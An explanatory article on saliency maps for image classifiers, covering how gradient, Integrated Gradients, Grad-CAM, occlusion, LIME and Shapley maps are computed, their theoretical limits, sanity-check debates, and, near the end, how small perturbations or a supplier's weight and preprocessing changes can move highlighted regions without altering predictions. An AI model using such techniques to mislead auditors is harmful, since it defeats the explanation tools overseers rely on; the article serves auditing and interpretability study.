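# Fooling saliency maps: how explanations that show where an image classifier looks can mislead observers

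## What is a saliency map, and how is one computed?

A saliency map is a picture that scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a model's output. For an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, the map is usually a heatmap over the picture. In a photo of a dog, the map might be bright on the dog's face and dark on the lawn behind it. Researchers also call it a feature-attribution map. They make these maps for neural networks because a network's arithmetic is too long to follow by eye, but people can read a heatmap in a second or two.

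Feature attribution is widely used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind it, call it one of the dominant interfaces between complex predictive models and the people who use them. The methods they cover apply to deep networks and ensembles of decision trees, with inputs ranging from photographs to sentences and protein sequences. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made maps for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and suggested that retina specialists might use them to settle borderline cases. A specialist who does so would want to know how easily someone could tamper with the map.

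### Class scores and probabilities

An image reaches a classifier as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The classifier turns that list into one number per class, the class score $S_c(x)$, where $x$ is the image and $c$ the class. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

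Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed saliency maps from class scores instead of probabilities, because a class's probability can rise when only another class's score falls. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 5, "cat" 3 and "car" 1. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities, giving "dog" about 87 per cent. If the score for "cat" falls to 1 and nothing else changes, the probability of "dog" rises to 96 per cent, although the network has found no more evidence of a dog. Many later methods also use scores.

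Most saliency maps are meant to rank the pixels of one image by their influence on the score of one class. "Influence" can mean several things, and each family of methods uses a different meaning.

### A linear example, and the gradient map

The meanings are closest in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant $b$: $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. In a small example, the image has three pixels and $b = 1$.

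| Pixel | Value | Weight (the gradient) | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |

The score is 3 − 2 + 4 + 1 = 6. Setting all three pixels to zero lowers it to 1. The last column shows how much each pixel contributes to this difference of 5. For example, blanking pixel 3 alone lowers the score by 4, whatever the values of the other two. So in a linear model, the gradient times the input is each feature's exact contribution, measured against a blank image. The gradient alone ranks the pixels differently. Pixel 1 comes first, because a one-unit change there changes the score most, and pixel 3 comes last.

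A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Close to a given image $x_0$, however, a linear function approximates its score well, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at $x_0$. Simonyan and colleagues compute them with a single backward pass through the network, the same procedure that supplies gradients during training. For a colour image they take the largest absolute value across the colour channels $h$:

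$$M_{ij} = \max_h \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijh}} \right|_{x_0}$$

This is the gradient map. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) had already used gradients to explain other kinds of classifier, and they kept the signs. A positive entry meant that increasing the feature would raise the predicted probability, and a negative entry meant that increasing it would lower the probability. The absolute value in the formula above removes the sign, so a pixel that counts against the class can appear as bright as one that counts for it.

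### Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes the network only very close to the image, where the score may be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the only input no importance, even though increasing that input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

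Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image and multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the class. In the toy function, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the values over all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues found was enough to come within 5 per cent of it. For the linear model above, with zeros as the baseline, the gradient is constant along the path, so the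 result is the last column of the table.

The choice of baseline affects which pixels the map can highlight. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, any pixel that equals the baseline gets zero. With a black baseline, the map can never highlight the black parts of a picture, even if the classifier depends on them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, but they concede that pure noise could meet this description as well as a black image.

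### Grad-CAM

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks. Each layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values where the filter responded strongly. Filters in the late layers tend to respond to whole object parts, and their feature maps still show roughly where those parts are.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build their heatmap from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of from pixels. First they compute how the class score changes with every cell of feature map $A^k$ and average those gradients over the map's $Z$ cells. The average is the weight of that feature map for the class. Then they add up the weighted maps and apply a ReLU:

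$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

If two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.3, a cell with values 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. A cell with values 1 and 4 gets 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which the ReLU turns into zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only evidence for the class because, they reasoned, negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they left out the ReLU, the maps sometimes spread beyond the target object.

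The resulting map is coarse. For the networks tested, it has only 14 by 14 cells, or 196 values for the entire image, which software smoothly enlarges to full size. The method also lacks the accounting property of Integrated Gradients. Bau (2024), in the course notes *Salience Maps*, writes that averaging the gradients has no simple theoretical justification beyond working well in practice, but that the method is fast and widely used.

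### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it and run the classifier again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a small grey square over every position in the image and recorded how far the output for the correct class fell. Bau recounts that in one of their pictures, the label "Pomeranian" depended heavily on the dog's face. Making one such map requires running the network hundreds of times.

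RISE, the method of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaces the sliding square with random masks that dim many regions at once. Each mask $M_n$ assigns every pixel $i$ a number between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible). The classifier scores each of the $N$ masked images, and the map is the average of the masks, weighted by those scores:

$$\text{map}(i) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(i)$$

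Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $f$ is the class probability, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ corrects for how often the masks leave a pixel visible. A pixel is bright if the probability tended to be high when that pixel was visible.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cuts the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out random selections of them. It then fits a linear model $g$ to the classifier's answers $f$ by minimising

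$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which patches survived, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered images that stay close to the original. The fitted weights are the explanation, and a limit on their number keeps it short (ten patches, in one of the authors' examples). Ribeiro and colleagues point out a blind spot themselves: if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can express the reason.

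None of these three methods needs access to a model's weights, so an auditor can use them on a closed system. They also share a weakness. A photograph with a grey square on it resembles nothing in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the model's score may fall for that reason alone.

Another way to score features is with Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. If the features are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their real ones, a feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders. Even an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try, so practical tools such as SHAP only approximate the values.

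### What the display leaves out

Screens display values in a fixed range, so software rescales a map before showing it. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes this step in its instructions for Grad-CAM, scaling the map to the interval from 0 to 1. A common method is to divide by the largest value. The three contributions in the table have absolute sizes 3, 2 and 4, which become 0.75, 0.5 and 1. A second model with weights a hundredth as large would have contributions of size 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04, which also become 0.75, 0.5 and 1. The two maps therefore look the same, even though the pixels change the first model's score by whole points and the second's by only hundredths of a point.

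Stretching a map so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1 exaggerates small differences. Scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, a nearly uniform map, become 1, 0.5 and 0. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues rescaled their maps to run from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this can hide properties such as the sum that Integrated Gradients preserves, but contend that it does not affect how people perceive the pictures. They may well be right about perception, but rescaling also means that a viewer cannot tell a strong influence from a faint one.

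### How to compare two maps

The simplest way to measure how much a saliency map has changed is top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that the old and new maps have in common. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) sets $k$ at 1,000 for photographs. Two unrelated maps of a 224-by-224-pixel image would share about 2 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels by chance.

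Rank correlation uses every pixel. Spearman's coefficient ranks the $n$ pixels in each map, takes the difference $d_i$ between each pixel's two ranks, and (if there are no ties) computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. Swapping the top two of five pixels lowers it to 0.9. If all the scores are positive and an attack makes them negative without changing their size, the correlation is −1 when signs are kept and 1 when absolute values are compared. Adebayo and colleagues report both versions. The correlation can also be low without an attack. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median correlation below 0.5 between different methods' explanations of the same prediction.

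The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from research on image quality. It compares small windows of the two pictures by their average brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The index, averaged over all windows, is 1 for identical pictures. Unlike the other two measures, it accounts for how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which makes it somewhat closer to what a person sees.

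One can say only that it is somewhat closer. The first two measures can drop steeply while a map keeps its general look. When Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise to photographs, on average less than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in place, although the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. In their experiments, the distance the map's centre of mass had moved tracked visible change better than the other measures did.

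### Small perturbations, and two kinds of attacker

Random noise is a crude tool. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input that someone has computed in order to alter the model's prediction, its saliency map or both. "Small" has an exact meaning, usually a cap on how far any single pixel value may move:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Ghorbani and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 8$ in many of their examples. That is about 3 per cent of the usual 0 to 255 range, which is hard to see, but it applies to every pixel at once. Other researchers cap the total squared change or the number of pixels that change.

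An outsider, such as someone who uploads a doctored photograph to a moderation service, can alter only the input. The model's weights stay fixed, and the attacker searches for a $\delta$ within the limit. The outsider may still know a good deal about the model. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, for example, follows the network's gradients, so the attacker needs the weights or a usable substitute for them.

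A company that trains a classifier and supplies it to a hospital or regulator chooses the weights, the architecture and the steps that prepare each image, so it can alter the model without changing the photographs. Molnar describes an experiment by Kindermans and colleagues that suggests how much freedom this gives the company, though they did not intend to deceive anyone. They added a constant shift to all the input images and adjusted the first layer of a network to cancel it. The predictions and gradients stayed the same, but explanations changed.

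The three-pixel model shows how that can happen. If we add 1 to every pixel and lower $b$ from 1 to −1.5, the score is still 6. But the gradient times the input changes from 3, −2 and 4 to 6, −3 and 4.5, so the most important pixel is now the first instead of the third.

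## Why does knowing where a model looks not show what it does there?

A saliency map can mark the right pixels without showing how the classifier uses them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) grants that a map can help a user find out which parts of a picture a classifier ignores, but argues that it gives no information about the remaining parts beyond their position. Her example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps. One is supposed to mark the evidence that the animal is a husky, the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and the two look essentially the same. Because the same bright patch would explain either label equally well, a user still does not know why the network classified the picture as a husky rather than a flute.

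One photograph is not enough to tell how often this happens. Rudin expects it to be common, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a picture's edges are the same whichever class a user asks about. Rescaling may also make the maps look more alike, because a face that contributes 4 points to the husky score and 0.04 to the flute score can end up equally bright in both.

Rudin also objects that researchers usually demonstrate their methods by showing only the map for the correct class. A reader sees the dog highlighted next to the word "husky" and concludes that the map and the classifier both work. But the maps for all the other classes might be identical, and this could be true even if the classifier were always wrong. With a gradient method, producing a map for another class, such as "flute", takes one more backward pass.

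The example reflects a more general argument. Rudin writes that an explanation that matched everything a model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She recommends using models that people can read directly instead. Any shorter explanation has to leave something out, and a model with only two inputs makes it easiest to see what a saliency map omits.

### Three rules that produce the same map

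Suppose that a classifier of chest X-rays responds to two regions. Region 1 is a shadow on the lung, and region 2 is a label that one hospital prints on its films. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when the region is visible and 0 when it is hidden, with values in between for a faded region. The film under examination has both, so the input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). The classifier might compute its disease score by any of these rules:

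- Both regions are necessary: $f = x_1 x_2$
- Either region suffices: $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$
- Each region adds half: $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$

For Integrated Gradients, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, so at every point on the path $x_1 = x_2 = \alpha$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = \alpha$ under the "both" rule, $1 - x_2 = 1 - \alpha$ under the "either" rule, and ½ under the "half" rule. The average over the path is the same each time:

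$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2}\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With two regions, a Shapley value is an average over only two orders. Under the "both" rule, the region that appears first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Under the "either" rule, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Under the "half" rule, each adds 0.5 in both orders. Each region therefore averages 0.5 under all three rules.

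| Rule | Output with both regions | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values | Output with one region removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

This map is useful because it shows a developer that the classifier uses the hospital's label, but she cannot tell from it which errors the classifier will make. If the classifier needs both regions, it will miss sick patients from every other hospital. If either region is enough, it will flag healthy patients at the hospital that prints the label.

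More careful computation would not change the scores, because they follow from two properties. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, here 1. Symmetry requires equal scores for inputs that play the same part in the function. Any method with both properties must therefore give 0.5 and 0.5 for all three rules. Sundararajan and colleagues offer both properties as reasons to prefer Integrated Gradients, and they chose the straight path because it is the only single path that always preserves symmetry.

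Rules that behave alike can also produce different maps. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), Integrated Gradients divides credit for a product of features in proportion to their powers, so for $x_1^2 x_2$ it gives ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$. But when each region is either fully visible or fully hidden, $x_1^2 x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ always have the same output. The extra credit for region 1 comes entirely from half-faded films, which hospitals don't produce. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a related case, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. At the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

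Methods without the completeness property can separate the three rules. Hiding one region at a time lowers the output by 1 under the "both" rule, 0.5 under the "half" rule and 0 under the third. The plain gradient at (1, 1) gives the same three values for each region. Under each rule, though, both regions get the same number, so the rules differ only in the size of the numbers. After rescaling, the "both" and "half" rules look identical again.

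### Signs, contrasts and interactions

Defenders of saliency maps can answer that the problem in Rudin's example is poor display. Suppose that the dog's face contributes +4 to the husky score and −4 to the flute score, while a bench in the background contributes +1 to both. The two maps are identical if they show absolute values, but including the signs shows that the face counts toward husky and against flute, which is the difference a user would want to see.

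To see why the network preferred one class to the other, we can also map the husky score minus the flute score. Integrated Gradients preserves weighted sums of models, so this map is the husky map minus the flute map. The face gets 4 − (−4) = 8, and the bench gets 0. This subtraction doesn't work for Grad-CAM, because its ReLU has already replaced the negative values with zero.

Signs and contrasts answer the objection about the husky and the flute, at least where the two classes draw on different evidence. They do not help with the three rules. Signs add nothing because all the scores there are already positive, and contrasts can hide the difference between rules. Suppose class A needs both regions, while either one is enough for class B. Both classes' maps give each region 0.5, so the contrast is zero everywhere, as if neither region affected the choice. But if one region disappears, A's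 score drops to 0 while B's stays at 1, and the classifier chooses B.

Interaction scores come closer to what is missing. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) introduces Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients twice: first to find the contribution of one feature, then to find how much of that contribution depends on another. If $\phi_i$ is the first result, the score of a pair is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j(\phi_i(x))$$

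For the "both" rule, the contribution of region 1 is $x_1x_2/2$, and the share of it that depends on region 2 is $x_1x_2/4$, or 0.25 on the film with both regions. The same calculation gives −0.25 for the "either" rule and 0 for the "half" rule. A positive score means that the regions work together, and a negative score means that they can replace each other. The paper's example is the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, rated it positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6 per cent. The interaction scores suggest that the ratings differed because the convolutional network mostly picked up negative pairs such as "movie not" and "movie bad".

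Sentences have few words. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and even a grid of 14 by 14 cells has 19,110 pairs, far too many to paint over the picture. Pairs also do not settle rules that involve three regions. Take $x_1x_2x_3$, for which all three are necessary, and compare it with

$$\tfrac{4}{9}(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) - \tfrac{1}{9}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$$

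When all three regions are visible, both functions equal 1 and have the same score for every feature and every pair. The first function falls to 0 if one region is hidden, while the second falls to 2/9. Scores for triples would distinguish the functions, but there are more triples than pairs, and the same problem would arise with four regions.

### The impossibility theorems

The three rules are a hand-picked example, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general for methods with two properties, completeness and what they call linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

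For such a model, the two properties together fix the score of feature $j$. It is the value of $j$'s own function at the input minus its value (or average value) at the baseline. This says how much the function has changed between two places and nothing about its direction at either. Take a pixel with brightness 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, and a baseline of 0. Consider three possible functions:

- one rises steadily, so that the output equals the brightness;
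- one rises to 1 at brightness 0.8 and is flat from there on;
- one rises to 1.2 at brightness 0.8 and then falls, passing through 1 at brightness 1.

All three outputs start at 0 and equal 1 at the input, so the pixel's score is 1 in each case. Brightening the pixel a little raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third.

To state the result, Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a map as a statistical test. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output depends on the brightness of the hospital's label, and she decides from the attribution scores alone. Her sensitivity is the chance that she detects a dependence when there is one, and her specificity is the chance that she reports none when there is none. Both figures refer to the least favourable model. The theorem is that, however she reads the scores,

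$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

An auditor who flips a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and one who always answers "yes" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both reach the limit, so the scores cannot guarantee an auditor anything better than guessing. A short summary must be the same for some pairs of different models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always find such a pair that differs in exactly the respect the auditor is asking about.

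The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the auditor cares about. A black baseline usually meets this condition. Second, for any chosen behavior near the input, the family of possible models must include one that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear elsewhere. This holds for ReLU networks of moderate size but not for linear models, for which attribution scores do give the right answer.

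The theorem applies only to methods that are both complete and linear. The plain gradient is not complete, and it always detects whether the output responds to a change in one feature, provided that the change is small enough. Grad-CAM is not complete either, so the theorem does not apply to it, but that is no reason to recommend it. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so real networks may be better behaved than the ones in the proof.

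Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at less extreme cases. In a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. They tested whether each method could tell if increasing a feature raises the output on average, and if the output responds unusually strongly to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an input) and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

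The poor result on images concerns single pixels, ten per picture. People who look at a heatmap judge whole regions, and a method that is useless for a single pixel might still be informative about a dog's head. But the theorem also extends to groups of features, so completeness and linearity would not guarantee that a method is informative about regions either.

Asking the model directly remains possible. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, an auditor can vary the feature at random $n$ times and watch for a change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this test never raises a false alarm and that, for one feature, its sensitivity is

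$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is how far the feature may move, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that counts, and $L$ limits how steeply the output can change. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate about 20,000 evaluations for a sensitivity above 90 per cent, which is still feasible for a model that answers in milliseconds.

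*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (carry overlapping information), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which is that several models can do a task about equally well while relying on different features. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the next. The paper works this out for decision trees and regression models. Neighbouring pixels also carry overlapping information, so one would expect a similar problem with photographs, but that is an extrapolation.

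### The defence that "where" was all that was promised

Some defenders of saliency maps can accept all of this because they made only modest claims for the maps. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into contributions from its features. They distinguish it from interpretability, which concerns whether people can predict or audit a model from its structure. They also hold that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a heatmap is trustworthy only if its makers report the baseline and the other choices behind it. On this view, saliency maps are not meant to explain why a classifier labels an image a husky rather than a flute.

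This position is consistent, but researchers advertise and use the methods for more than it covers. The abstract of the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients mentions debugging networks and extracting rules from them, and both require some idea of what the network does with its inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. But a feature that matters a great deal can still score zero, because the model's output can rise and fall again between the baseline and the input.

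The modest defence also requires the map to be right about where the model looks. If a map would look much the same for a network that had learned nothing, it would not show even that.

### Maps of networks with random weights

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), reported that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks. The fuller version of the work, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this observation into a test. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained network's last layer with random numbers and made the map again. They then randomised the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on photographs. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that had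 stayed the same could not depend on that learning.

The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed. Two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues had randomized. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient map that produces crisp pictures by setting negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM heatmap. The maps from both methods also resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

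Integrated Gradients maps of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The correlation between the original and new maps stayed high when it was computed on absolute values. When signs were included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so its maps still contain the picture even if the gradient is pure noise.

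In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images instead of randomising the weights, and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels to more than 95 per cent accuracy. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The Guided Backpropagation map changed as well, but it still assigned positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, and an analyst could have mistaken it for a sensible map. The shape of the digit also remained clearly visible in the Integrated Gradients map.

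Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had meanwhile replied to the earlier paper in *A Note about* (2018). They attributed their method's apparent insensitivity to the analysis's use of absolute values and its choice of handwritten digits, where nearly 80 per cent of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, all of those pixels get a score of zero in every network, trained or random, and the shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Even two lists of random positive numbers reach a correlation above 0.8 when half of their entries are shared zeros.

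When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell sharply as soon as the output layer became random, then levelled off at about 0.4. Two lists of random numbers have roughly the same correlation after both are multiplied by the pixel values of the same digit, so the remaining correlation did not reflect anything the network had learned. When they kept the signs of the scores and included all the pixels, the correlation fell to zero. In signed pictures of an "8", parts of the digit flipped from positive to negative as the network's weights became random. The sum of the scores also approached zero, which rescaled pictures cannot show.

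Sundararajan and Taly were right about the numbers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass changes when the weights are randomized. But people usually see the results as a single-colour heatmap, which doesn't distinguish positive values from negative ones. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge this. They say they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy, only that the earlier paper did not show them to be untrustworthy, and they ask for more careful displays.

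### Were the test tasks to blame?

Another reply is that the maps for a trained and a random network may match because of the images used. In a picture from the handwritten-digit set, the digit is the only object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and that the map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the network. Ordinary photographs with one centred object could have the same effect.

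The researchers designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, half of the digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to tell damaged digits from whole ones. In another, a digit could appear with a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another to recognise the added shape, each with 99 per cent accuracy. In a third, two small photographs appeared side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.

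Guided Backpropagation passed the test on all of these tasks. In Yona and Greenfeld's printed examples, the trained network's map highlights the relevant object, while a random network's map covers both objects. They conclude that the earlier failure may be an artefact of the tasks, and that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation. They still accept that a useful method must depend on the model.

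Yona and Greenfeld's result disproves the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. But most photographs that people want explained resemble the original test images more than they resemble the espresso and the baboon. For those photographs, the map from a trained network can still look like the map from a random one, so it gives a user little evidence of what the network has learned. They also tested only two methods and judged the maps by eye.

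Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the test's scoring in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The test rewards maps that change, so a method that drew a new random pattern every time would get nearly the best possible score. This is because the SSIM formula has the covariance of the two maps in its numerator, and the covariance of unrelated random patterns is close to zero. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well on the test.

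Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should also stay partly the same when the top layers of a network are randomised, because the lower layers are left intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, whether or not they are random, so the lake should be dark in the maps from before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

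They compared the randomisation test with a second test, in which they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation did considerably better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. So did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a share of the class score back from layer to layer. Several members of the team had helped to invent LRP, and the team acknowledges that blurred photographs are unnatural inputs. Still, they sensibly advise using randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether a map responds to the network at all, not as a way to rank methods.

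Recent work mostly uses the test in this way, and the results are still uneven. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, a relative of LRP, and applies the test to it. Randomizing the last three layers of a photograph classifier left a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the old and new maps. The paper cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among others. But the last layers turn visual features into class scores, so a map that stays the same when they are randomized can hold very little information about why one class beat another. The correlation measures the problem Rudin described with the husky and the flute.

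SmoothGrad, which had passed in 2018, did less well on a classifier of crop diseases. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested 40 images of apple plants:

| Part of the network randomised | Grad-CAM correlation | SmoothGrad correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, whatever the classifier has learned. The last row does not fit that conclusion well. The image is the same in every row, so if its structure alone produced the map, the correlation should have stayed high to the end. The figures fit better with Binder and colleagues' point about lower layers. SmoothGrad seems to depend much more on the visual features the network has learned than on how the final layers combine them into a diagnosis.

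Medical researchers have adopted the check too. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) runs it on 200 X-rays with two types of network before examining whether maps can warn of a wrong diagnosis. Other researchers compare maps with masks of the diseased area. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) made this kind of comparison and found that larger models' maps do not reliably match the masks better. A poor match is hard to interpret, though. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf under the insect. An evaluator with a box drawn around the butterfly would count the leaf as an error, but the network may well have been using it.

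## How can a barely visible change to an image move the highlighted region?

A small change to an image can completely change a classifier's gradient map while its output stays the same. For example, take a model that outputs the larger of two pixel values, $g(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and depends only on the first pixel, so the gradient map is (1, 0). If an attacker lowers the first pixel by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, the input becomes (0.99, 1.00). The output is still 1.00, but the gradient map is now (0, 1), so all the highlighting has moved to the second pixel.

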